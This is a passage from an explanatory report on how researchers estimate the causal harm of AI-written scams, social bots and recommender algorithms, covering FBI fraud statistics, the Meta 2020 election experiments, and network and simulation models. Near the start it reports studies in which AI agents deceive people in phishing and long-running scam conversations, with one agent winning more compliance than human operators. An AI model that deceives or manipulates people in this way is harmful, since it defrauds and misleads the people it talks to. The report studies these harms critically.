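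Clicks in these experiments also overstate what a real campaign would achieve. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, whereas filters at Bethany and colleagues' university caught about 95% of phishing attempts over 60 days. A click is also several steps away from a theft, and a survey answer is even further from one. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people how they would respond to AI-written messages, and it distinguishes their answers from what they would do in their own inboxes.

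AI may already be better than people at scams that depend on long conversations. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that in a week-long blinded study by Gressel and colleagues, compliance with requests was 46% for an AI agent and 18% for human operators. Study participants were not handing over their savings, and real scammers may spend months on a victim. But Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed 145 scam industry insiders, estimate that 87% of the industry's labour consists of conversational tasks that software could readily take over. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many investment scams with trafficked people as forced labour. Because this labour is already cheap for the criminals, AI would have to win more trust or reach more victims to add much harm.

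### Who decides that a fraud involved AI?

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 figures, recording 22,364 complaints and about $893 million in losses. These made up 2% of all complaints and about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses. A press release reproduced in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* listed AI-related complaints among the costliest.

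A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The process therefore starts with the person complaining, who usually cannot examine the software behind a voice, profile or chat. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add labels, but the definition does not require them to confirm that anyone used AI. It would cover a victim who correctly recognised a cloned voice, one who mistook a human caller for AI, and one who put money into a fake fund that advertised "AI trading", but it would miss a victim who never suspected that a chatbot had written the messages.

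The count could therefore be too high or too low, and the FBI stresses that it may be too low. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses but more than $8 billion of losses overall, which the bureau presents as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. But we would see the same gap if most investment scams used no AI at all. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* made the opposite mistake by describing the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", although the label requires only a mention of AI.

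Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not show how much of the loss AI caused. The FBI assigns the whole reported loss to each complaint, so if a victim loses $400,000 over six months to someone who used one AI-generated profile photograph, all $400,000 counts as AI-related, although a stolen photograph might have worked just as well. Estimating the loss AI caused would require subtracting what the same criminals would have taken without it.

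Reported losses from investment fraud were $4.6 billion in 2023, $6.6 billion in 2024 and $8.6 billion in 2025. If none of the $632 million in AI-related losses would have happened without AI, AI would account for about 30% of the increase from 2024 to 2025. The true share could be higher if many victims failed to mention AI, or close to zero if the scammers would have found the same victims another way. We can't tell from the FBI's figures whether AI-related losses rose as the tools improved, because the label did not exist in earlier years.

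## How can the effect of the automated part be measured?

To estimate how much a bot network or a recommender system contributed to a harm, researchers need to know what people would have done without it. Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Suppose Y is 1 if a woman votes for a certain candidate and 0 if she doesn't. Y(1) is her vote if she sees the bots' posts, and Y(0) is her vote if she does not. The effect of the posts on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because she either saw them or she didn't. Researchers therefore try to estimate the average effect across many people:

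E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The obvious shortcut is to compare people who saw the posts with people who did not. Suppose 80% of the first group vote for the candidate and 40% of the second. If the bots mostly reached his existing supporters, all of the 80% might have voted for him anyway. The gap adds together the effect on the people who saw the posts and a difference that was there already:

gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | exposed] + (E[Y(0) | exposed] − E[Y(0) | not exposed])

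In this example the first part is zero and the second is 40 points.

In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 networks that had hidden who was behind their accounts and that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had removed. Among nearly 73,000 survey participants, those who had seen posts from either of two such networks tended to be worse at telling true claims from false ones. This association largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, politics and media habits. They warn against treating even the adjusted figures as causal, because an unmeasured difference between the groups could easily have produced them.

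### Paying people to follow a bot

Researchers can randomly assign people to see the posts or not. The two groups would have had about the same average outcome without the posts, so any difference between their averages is an estimate of the posts' effect.

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, did this with their own bots. In October 2017 they surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 each to follow a bot for a month. It retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side, though participants did not know in advance that the messages would come from that side.

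Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points in a conservative direction on a seven-point scale, away from the views the bot was passing on. Democrats moved 0.02 points in a liberal direction, which could easily be chance. So even the direction of an effect can be hard to guess from what a bot posts.

Only 57% of the Republicans who received the offer followed the bot, so 0.12 understates the effect on those who did. Dividing 0.12 by 0.57 gives about 0.2, close to Bail and colleagues' estimate of 0.19. The division assumes that the offer had no effect on people who turned it down, which is plausible. Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question about the tweets correctly. That estimate assumes that the offer had no effect on anyone else, including people who followed the bot but read its tweets less carefully. This is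 hard to believe, so the estimate of about 0.2 is safer.

The experiment measured the effect of paying people to read opposing messages for a month from an account they knew was a bot. A covert network that flatters its own side might have a different effect. Bail and colleagues also could not tell whether the Republicans had reacted to the opposing arguments, to seeing more political content of any kind, or to the women and members of minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted.

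### The 2020 election experiments

Researchers who run a bot control only one account in a feed. To measure the effect of the recommender system itself, someone has to change it for some users but not others, and usually only the platform can do that. Meta ran a series of such experiments with outside academics during the 2020 American presidential election.

The researchers recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of people's feeds and surveyed them before and after the election. Meta's software altered the feeds of a randomly chosen group, from 24 September to 23 December in most of the experiments. The academics published their plans in advance, took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication.

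Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recommender system with a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from people and pages that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes an experiment that removed political adverts for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods (*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*). Another experiment took reshared posts out of the feed. Iyer (2023) describes it, along with several of the others, in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election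 Research Studies*.

| Change to the feed | What people then saw on Facebook | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources, as a share of the feed | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, and less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% of views from such sources, compared with 53.7% | None measurable on eight outcomes |
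| No political adverts | No political adverts | None detectable |
| No untrustworthy sources | About 70% less from such sources | None measurable on ten outcomes |

Several experiments greatly changed what people saw, but none detected a change in their political views. If the recommender system strongly shaped opinions from week to week, at least one experiment should probably have detected an effect.

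The results don't rule out weaker or slower effects. Of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation to the project, 1.3% agreed to take part, and they may have been more settled in their views or more interested in politics than other users. Three months is also a short time, since people form political opinions over years.

The last experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. The median user got only 1.1% of what they saw from untrustworthy sources, so there was little to remove. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. The experiment found no effect on heavy consumers either, but its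 estimates for them are less precise.

Rizoiu also points out that "untrustworthy" covered only sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged at least twice. Misleading posts from all other sources counted as trustworthy. By one estimate, misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of the posts they did flag.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

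The result of an experiment also depends on what the control group sees. Starting around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes applied to ordinary users, including the control group in the experiment by Guess and colleagues, but the published paper did not mention them.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to measure the difference with a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the fraction of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower. Guess and colleagues had reported that the recommender system showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that much of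 this reduction may have come from the emergency changes, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual system protects people from misinformation.

A rough calculation shows how much the changes might matter. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the recommender system showed 24% less untrustworthy content on those days than it normally would, its average over the whole experiment was about 13% below normal. Correcting for that shrinks the 40.9% reduction to about 32%, so the usual system would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. The calculation treats every day alike and assumes that the two groups of researchers measured the same thing, which isn't quite true. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them.

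Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that *Science* published alongside the criticism, as Courthouse News reported. They had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair general caution, but readers could not learn from it that the ranking system changed halfway through. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

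This criticism applies less to the finding about attitudes. The emergency changes made the recommender system's feed cleaner, which widened its difference from the newest-first feed, yet people's attitudes still did not measurably diverge. By contrast, the later experiment on untrustworthy sources removed posts from feeds that Meta had already cleaned up, which would have made any effect smaller and harder to find.

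### Switching an algorithm off is not the reverse of switching it on

The 2020 experiments took the recommender system away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing one. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help. They randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the experiment.

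People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president. Across all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Their party loyalties did not change. People who switched the other way hardly changed.

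Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Taking a recommender system away for three months from someone who has used it for five years therefore doesn't show what she would think if she had never used it. But that is usually what people want to know when they ask whether an algorithm changed public opinion.

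This weakens the reassuring reading of the 2020 results, though it doesn't overturn them. X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid the default setting may react to it unusually. The effect also came from two fairly small groups, of 626 and 580 people. Even so, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so their experiment could have missed a shift slightly smaller than the one on X.

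### When nobody ran an experiment

Most harms happen without random assignment, so researchers have to build a comparison from whatever records exist. Bagchi and colleagues' before-and-after estimate and the study of false cancer claims on Twitter are both interrupted time series, which assume that the earlier pattern would have continued without the interruption.

The 24% depends heavily on that assumption, because the supposed interruption began on election day, when interest in political news and the supply of false stories about voting were also changing. Bagchi and colleagues mention that election misinformation may have surged, in which case the emergency changes had an effect larger than 24%. The public also doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes started, which makes it hard to compare before and after.

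Adding a comparison group removes some of these rival explanations. Bagchi and colleagues partly did this by measuring views of untrustworthy news as a fraction of all news views, which cancels out a general rise in news reading. The full method is called difference-in-differences. For example, if a platform stopped fact-checking in one country but continued in a neighboring one, we could track the share of the posts people see that are false in each country.

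| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that stopped | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 |
| Country that continued | 1.5% | 2.0% | +0.5 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the changes, 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points. The two countries can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes that the first country's figure would also have risen by 0.5 points if fact-checking had continued. Researchers usually check whether the two figures moved together in earlier years, but that cannot show that they would have continued to do so. An election in only one of the countries would spoil the comparison. A shared language would make the estimate too small, because false posts from the first country would spread to the second and raise its figure too.

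When no single country is a good match, the synthetic control method builds one by mixing several. Suppose the share of false posts was 4% in the affected country before the change, 3% in a second country and 6% in a third. A mix of two-thirds of the second and one-third of the third also gives 4%. If the mix tracks the affected country closely for several years before the change, it can stand in for what would have happened there without the change. If the second country later rises to 3.3% and the third to 6.9%, the mix rises to 4.5%. If the affected country has reached 5.1% by then, the estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points.

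To judge whether a gap of 0.6 is large, researchers repeat the procedure on countries where nothing changed and see how often a gap that size appears by chance. The method fails if the event also affected the countries used for comparison. After the strikes on Yandex, people claimed that Russian accounts had gone silent in American, German and British politics at once. If that were true, few unaffected countries would be left to compare against.

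Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, which looks like a good opportunity for either method. But researchers would need comparable figures on what people saw on Facebook in several countries over several years, and Meta holds those figures.

### When one person's feed changes another's

All the experiments on feeds described so far assigned individuals to conditions and compared them as though each person's outcome depended only on their own feed. That assumption often fails because people share what they see. Statisticians call this interference, and it means that Y(1) and Y(0) are no longer enough to describe a person's possible outcomes, which also depend on what their friends received.

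Suppose each user of a network sees ten false posts a week. Two come directly from bots, five are posts that bots started and friends reshared, and three have nothing to do with bots. An experimenter hides the bots' accounts from 1% of users. Those users now see eight false posts, because their friends still see and reshare the bots' posts. The experimenter concludes that bots account for two of the ten posts. If the platform removed the bots for everybody, the number would fall to three, so bots actually account for seven.

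Rally Forge, an American marketing firm, ran the most successful political network in Appel and colleagues' study, using fake profiles that posed as ordinary citizens. Its posts reached 13.4 million Facebook users. About 1.3 million of them saw the posts directly from the firm's accounts, and the other 12 million or so saw them only because somebody outside the network had reshared them. Across all the networks in the study, fewer than 6% of the people who saw such posts on Facebook reshared any. An experiment that hid only the firm's own accounts from some users would have missed most of its reach.

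The 2020 experiments had the same difficulty. Iyer notes that people with the newest-first feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds came from the recommender system, which had already influenced what those friends found and shared.

People usually want to know the total treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone received the change minus the average if nobody did. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (2022) gives the example of a new recommendation engine on LinkedIn, where one member's increased activity can affect the activity of their connections.

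One remedy is to assign whole groups of friends together. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of users, does this. Its software maps the follows, messages, likes, comments and shares between users, then sorts users into clusters with as few links between clusters as possible. Kuaishou then randomly chooses which clusters get the new feature. Most sharing stays inside a cluster, so less of the effect leaks into the comparison group. Min and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the leakage in an experiment on sharing and gave more accurate results than assigning users individually.

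Some effects spread between clusters, for example through a viral post or a newspaper article about the bots. If an operation does most of its damage by making people distrust an election, as may have happened in 2016, the news coverage reaches both groups and the experiment shows no difference between them. The problem is worse in a market, because a large sale changes the price for every trader at once and leaves no group unaffected.

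### Why small effects stay hidden

Most persuasion has small effects. *Maps Without Destinations?* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) describes a review of 49 field experiments on campaigning in American elections, which estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was close to zero. Such an effect can still matter, because a change of 0.1 percentage points in an election with 150 million votes is 150,000 votes.

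Detecting a change that small takes an enormous experiment. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and d is the change to be detected. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real effect, which researchers call 80% power. In an evenly split vote p is 0.5, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. For a change of 0.1 points,

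n = 16 × 0.25 / 0.001² = 4,000,000

in each group. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

The formula can also give the smallest effect that an experiment of a given size could reliably detect. An experiment that split 23,377 people, the total in Nyhan and colleagues' study, into two equal groups could reliably detect a change in the vote of about 1.85 points or more. Detecting a shift of 0.385 points, which would have cancelled Trump's 2016 margin in Wisconsin, would take about 270,000 people in each group.

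The real requirement is larger, partly because few people see much of what bots post. In Appel and colleagues' data, 1% of Facebook users accounted for 55% of the views of deceptive networks' posts. If one person in ten sees the posts and they shift the vote in that group by one point, the average effect over everyone is 0.1 points. Appel and colleagues also went back to the 2020 feed experiments to see whether a different feed reduced exposure to these networks. Too few participants had seen the networks' posts to give a clear answer after accounting for the general drop in activity.

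Assigning clusters to capture the effect of sharing also requires more people, because friends resemble each other and so a hundred friends provide less information than a hundred strangers. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of only 0.01 in how their members vote, the required sample grows from four million to about eight million.

An experiment needs fewer people if more is known about them beforehand. If earlier surveys or voting records explain 80% of the variation in how people vote, the number required per group falls by 80%, from four million to 800,000. Min and colleagues use past behaviour in a similar way to recover some of the precision lost through clustering. But 800,000 people per group is still far more than any of the 2020 experiments surveyed, and a platform would have to agree to run an experiment of that size.

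A finding of "no detectable effect" needs to be reported with the size of effect that the study could have detected. It doesn't show whether an algorithm contributed to a close result.

### Who is allowed to look

Which of these methods researchers can use depends on the data they can get. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives them two ways to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask for data that is already public on the platform, and since 29 October 2025, those vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

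The law gives researchers a right to records, and with good records they could run a difference-in-differences or interrupted time series analysis. It doesn't require platforms to randomise feeds. A team studying the effect on a German election might get the data it needs, but a team studying only an American election has no comparable right.

Access elsewhere has mostly shrunk. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that X and Reddit had become less open and that the Facebook dataset they used had not been updated since 2022. They also note that researchers register their experiments in advance but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its feed to look better. When Meta ended its US fact-checking, it also ended the supply of verdicts that the 2020 project used to decide which sources were untrustworthy. Rizoiu reports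 that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say the intervention they tested "is no longer possible" in the United States.

Wagner said the 2020 studies with Meta were rigorous, but that the company had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the academics involved, agree that companies have too much power over access to data. They reject the charge that the project let Meta control how the variables were coded. Both positions can be right, since a company can decide which experiments take place without interfering in the analysis.

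Researchers have found some ways to study recommendation algorithms without the platforms' help. One team used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the company's permission, and found that moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed how people felt about the other party. Others audit TikTok with automated accounts that watch chosen videos, then compare their recommendations with a control account's. *Disinformation Impact and Platform Algorithm Assessments* (Rogers, Koronska and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study in which such audits proved hard to reproduce and their results quickly went out of date.

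These methods show what volunteers or test accounts see. At the end of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 599 of the 4,965 participants ran the extension that recorded their feeds, and it worked only on desktop computers. Outsiders can't measure exposure to covert networks this way, because only the platform has records of who saw which post. Appel and colleagues had the best exposure data of any academics on the subject, but it covered only the networks that Meta had caught and kept records of.

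## What can simulations and network models show?

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they can model how posts or orders spread and check that the model roughly reproduces what happened. They then remove one party, run the model again and treat the difference as that party's effect. In the simulation of the 2010 flash crash, which used a similar method, a sale like the fund's was enough to make prices collapse. Researchers using this method must always assume what everyone else would have done without the missing party, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption.

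### Deleting accounts from a recorded network

Shao and colleagues used this approach to test how much the spread of unreliable articles depended on likely bots. They used a record of who had retweeted whom among 227,363 accounts in the six months before the 2016 American election. They ranked the accounts by bot score and removed them one at a time, starting with the most bot-like, along with every retweet each account had made or received. They then repeated this with accounts ranked by how often others retweeted them, and by how often they retweeted others.

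Removing the most retweeted accounts first reduced the spread of the links most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. This method was almost certain to reduce the number of retweets most, because it starts with the accounts that have the most retweets to delete. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores first was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. It also cut the number of retweets well once about 10% of accounts were gone. Shao and colleagues concluded that disconnecting a small percentage of the accounts most likely to be bots could virtually eliminate the spread of these links.

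However, 10% of the network is about 22,700 accounts, and only 6% of accounts in Shao and colleagues' random sample scored above the cut-off for a bot. If the network had a similar share of bots, a 10% cut would remove about 9,000 accounts that they would have classed as people.

The deletion rule can also overstate or understate a bot's effect. Suppose 1,000 people retweet the false story about the bank, 300 from a bot's post and 700 from the television presenter's. Deleting the bot removes 300 retweets. If the presenter found the story through the bot, the bot's true effect was 1,000 retweets. If 250 of the 300 also follow the presenter and would have retweeted her post instead, it was 50. The recorded network is the same in both cases.

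Twitter's records make it especially easy to underestimate the influence of bots that retweet other people's posts, because Twitter linked each retweet to the original author even if the reader saw the post through another account. If a bot retweets a post and forty of its followers then retweet it from the bot, the data link all forty to the author, so deleting the bot from the data removes only one retweet.

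DeVerna and colleagues made the test harder by ranking 47,012 accounts based on their activity in January and February 2020, then removing them in that order from a network covering March to October. This shows whether a ranking can predict which accounts will matter later, which moderators need to know. But they still assumed that removing an account eliminates the retweets of its posts, so the test can't show what its audience would have shared instead.

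### Posts that set off other posts

Someone who sees a link and posts it afresh doesn't appear in a retweet network, but the timing of the new post may give a clue to where it came from. Researchers often analyse timing with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks, and they can also describe trades that set off other trades. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, give the basic formula:

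λ(t) = λ₀(t) + Σ φ(t − Tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of posting at time t. The first term, λ₀(t), is the rate that outside triggers such as news reports would produce on their own. The sum runs over all earlier posts. Tᵢ is the time of post i, and φ is how much that post still adds to the rate, given its age.

Suppose that at nine o'clock outside triggers are producing 2 posts an hour about the bank, a bot's recent post adds 1 an hour, and the presenter's adds 7. The total rate is 10 an hour, so a new post at that moment has a 20% chance of coming from an outside trigger, 10% from the bot's post and 70% from the presenter's. Researchers choose the rates that best fit the recorded posting times, then add up these probabilities for each source over all the posts.

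The branching factor, n, is the average number of posts that one post directly sets off. As *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) explains, one outside trigger leads to n posts in the first generation, n² in the second, n³ in the third and so on. If n is below 1, the total, including the original, is 1 / (1 − n). The total is 10 posts when n is 0.9 and 20 when n is 0.95, so a small error in n can double the estimated effect.

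Researchers can use the fitted model to delete a group. Suppose people post 100 links for outside reasons, and each human post sets off 0.5 more human posts. Bots post 1,000 links, each of which sets off 0.2 human posts. The number of human posts is then

(100 + 0.2 × 1,000) / (1 − 0.5) = 600.

Without the bots, people would have written 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200 posts, so the bots caused 400 of the 600 human posts. Half of those 400 were direct responses to bots, and the other half were responses to people who had responded.

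*Disinformation Warfare* (2018) applied this method to links posted by about 1,000 Russian trolls. It estimated that the trolls had caused 0.01% of ordinary Twitter users' posts of those links, 0.62% of those on Reddit, and 0.93% of those on /pol/, 4chan's political board. Their influence on Twitter was about four times as large for links to the Russian state broadcaster RT as for links to other news.

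The trolls came from a 1% sample of tweets, and Twitter later announced that it had found 1,000 more, along with over 50,000 automated accounts. The model would have attributed posts by any of these additional accounts to ordinary users. It would also have counted anything that spread through Facebook as an outside trigger, because the data did not cover Facebook. The estimates change with the data. The 2018 figure for news links on Twitter, excluding links to RT, was 0.61%, while *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019) cites 1.29% from another analysis of news links and reports 0.8% for images. All of these shares are small, but they cover only reposting.

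A Hawkes model can also attribute the effect of a shared trigger to influence. If a television bulletin mentions the bank at nine, bots may post within seconds and people within minutes, in the same order as if the people had copied the bots. Unless the researcher allows the outside rate to jump at nine, the model will tend to attribute the people's posts to the bots. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) discusses this problem using tweets about the discovery of the Higgs boson, where it is hard to tell from the volume of posts alone how much came from media coverage and how much from users influencing each other.

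### One account's effect on a network

People who follow each other often have similar interests, so they may post the same story without either influencing the other. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, tried to separate this resemblance from influence. For every account in a network, they compared the number of tweets it would post about a story if account j took part in spreading it with the number if j did not. The effect of j is the average difference:

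ζⱼ = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(j takes part) − Yᵢ(j does not)]

N is the number of accounts, and Yᵢ is the number of tweets that account i posts about the story. Yᵢ can depend on what the other accounts in the network post, so the definition allows for interference.

Smith and colleagues used a statistical model to predict whichever of the two numbers they could not observe. In their model, an account's expected number of tweets depends on whether it is a source of the story and on how much of the story reaches it through chains of retweets, with less effect at each extra step. It also depends on the account's popularity and community, which are meant to account for similarities between people who follow each other.

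Researchers tested the method on the 2017 French presidential election, using 28.9 million tweets from the 30 days before the final vote. Software sorted the tweets into topics, and the researchers picked out unsubstantiated allegations about Emmanuel Macron's finances. The network that spread these allegations in English had 1,897 accounts.

| Account | Who ran it | Tweets | Followers | Estimated effect |
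|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela_Moore13 | Internet Research Agency | 10 | 56,000 | 1.65 |
| RT_America | Russian broadcaster | 39 | 386,000 | 1.55 |
| JackPosobiec | Jack Posobiec, a real American | 28 | 23,000 | 1.43 |
| TEN_GOP | Internet Research Agency | 12 | 112,000 | 1.38 |
| Anonymised user | Not disclosed | 12 | 19,000 | 0.41 |

Smith and colleagues stress that Pamela_Moore13 had four times the effect of the anonymised user, although the two looked alike on ordinary measures. However, Pamela_Moore13 had about three times as many followers. The method did pick out two accounts that the American Congress and Twitter had separately identified as Russian. This is good evidence that it can find accounts worth investigating, but it does not confirm the estimated effects, because Congress and Twitter had established who ran the accounts, not how many tweets they had caused.

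The size of the estimates is harder to believe. An effect of 1.65 means 1.65 extra tweets per account. If that average covers the whole English network, an account that posted ten tweets caused about 3,100 extra ones. Most of these must come from the modelled chains of exposure. The published comparison gives no margins of error. The adjustment also covers only what the researchers measured. If two people read the same leaked documents on another website, one would appear to have influenced the other unless their popularity and community explained the similarity.

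### Simulated people and bots

In an agent-based model, each simulated person has traits and follows rules, and researchers watch what happens when many of them interact. *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MADD, which simulates ordinary people, malicious bots that spread false stories and helpful bots that correct them.

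The researchers based the simulated people on real X accounts, about 100 from each of six communities such as politics and sport. A language model read each user's posts and rated their interests and how hard they would be to fool. The researchers then linked the users into a network in which most connections stay within a community and a few users have very many. At each step, some users see the story, decide whether to believe it and may repost it. Users become easier to fool after false posts and harder to fool after corrections.

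When the helpful bots started early, factual corrections worked better than emotional stories in the business, politics and technology communities. Neither did much in entertainment. Corrections that started later had little effect, and in politics they sometimes made things worse.

Qiao and colleagues obtained these results by comparing runs with and without corrections. Malicious bots were present in every run, so the comparison doesn't measure their contribution. Removing them would have been easy, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically vary the proportions of bots. They made 15% of the accounts malicious bots, the top of the range that Smith and colleagues cite for all bots on Twitter, including harmless ones.

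In MADD, the share of users spreading the false story rises quickly, peaks and then declines, as in studies of real rumours. This is the main check on the model's realism, but its rules make users less likely to share a story the more often they have seen it, so a decline is expected. The researchers also checked their formula for how users' trust changes against ratings by a language model, not against data from people.

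#### Letting a language model play the people

In many newer simulations, a language model decides what each person does. This makes behaviour richer, but it can also make the results depend on details that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When GPT-5.2 played, changing the description of the agents from a paragraph to a bullet list with the same meaning lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a change of format changed cooperation by about 1 point.

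Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. Doubling the number of posts in each agent's feed from five to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%, while changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference. Because nobody could have known in advance which choices would matter, anyone who uses such a simulation to estimate the effect of bots should repeat it with different wording, settings and language models. Ye and colleagues ask for the strictest checks when the results might guide policy.

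The agents may also be too much alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that they tend to behave like an "average persona". This is a serious weakness when comparing bots with people, because the supersharers in the 2020 Twitter study were far from average. A simulation without them would probably attribute to bots much of what supersharers do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which agents reproduced 76% of experimental findings in marketing research. That is impressive, but a researcher studying a new question can't tell whether the agents' result is one of those that experiments would contradict.

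### Predicting engagement in a changed world

In *Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling! Counterfactual Analysis of Social Media Engagement*, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) predicted how many likes, shares, comments and emoji reactions posts would receive over seven days. They used about a million Facebook posts from discussions of misinformation about bushfires, climate change, vaccines and COVID-19, and 746,653 posts from 41 accounts that experts had linked to coordinated operations. Their model combined a post's early engagement with Google search interest in its subject. They also asked what would have happened if the search interest had been weaker, had come earlier or had lasted for a different length of time.

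Search interest clearly helps to predict engagement. With the full search data, the best version of the model had a typical error of 0.113 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.189 for the same type of model without search data. With altered search data, the best version's error was between 0.170 and 0.236. But nobody observed the engagement that altered search interest would have produced, so those predictions can't be checked against a true figure. If the researchers compared them with the engagement that actually occurred, the errors show how accurate the model is when its data is incomplete or shifted, not how well it predicts what would happen if search interest changed.

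They also used the model to estimate how much engagement each of 492 X users caused, and compared the result with an existing ranking based on people's judgements of which of two users was more influential. The rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ranking the users by follower count gave a correlation of 0.49.

This agreement does not validate the causal claim. The judges rated how influential people seemed, without knowing what would have happened if any of those people had stayed silent. Suppose a campaigner's followers like everything she posts, but would have liked somebody else's post on the subject if she hadn't posted. Both the judges and the model might rank her highly, although she added almost nothing. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects, so a model that overstated every effect tenfold would still score 0.57. Tian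 and Rizoiu acknowledge that no accepted true measure of influence exists, and that the platform's algorithm and the connections between users may distort their estimates.

### Several models, one history

In the earlier calculation, 1,000 bot posts led to 400 of the 600 human posts. A second model, in which the bots influenced nobody and outside triggers led to 300 human posts instead of 100, also gives 300 / (1 − 0.5) = 600. Both models reproduce the totals exactly, but deleting the bots leaves 200 human posts in the first and all 600 in the second. Posting times can help us choose between them, though not when the same news reached the bots first and the people later.

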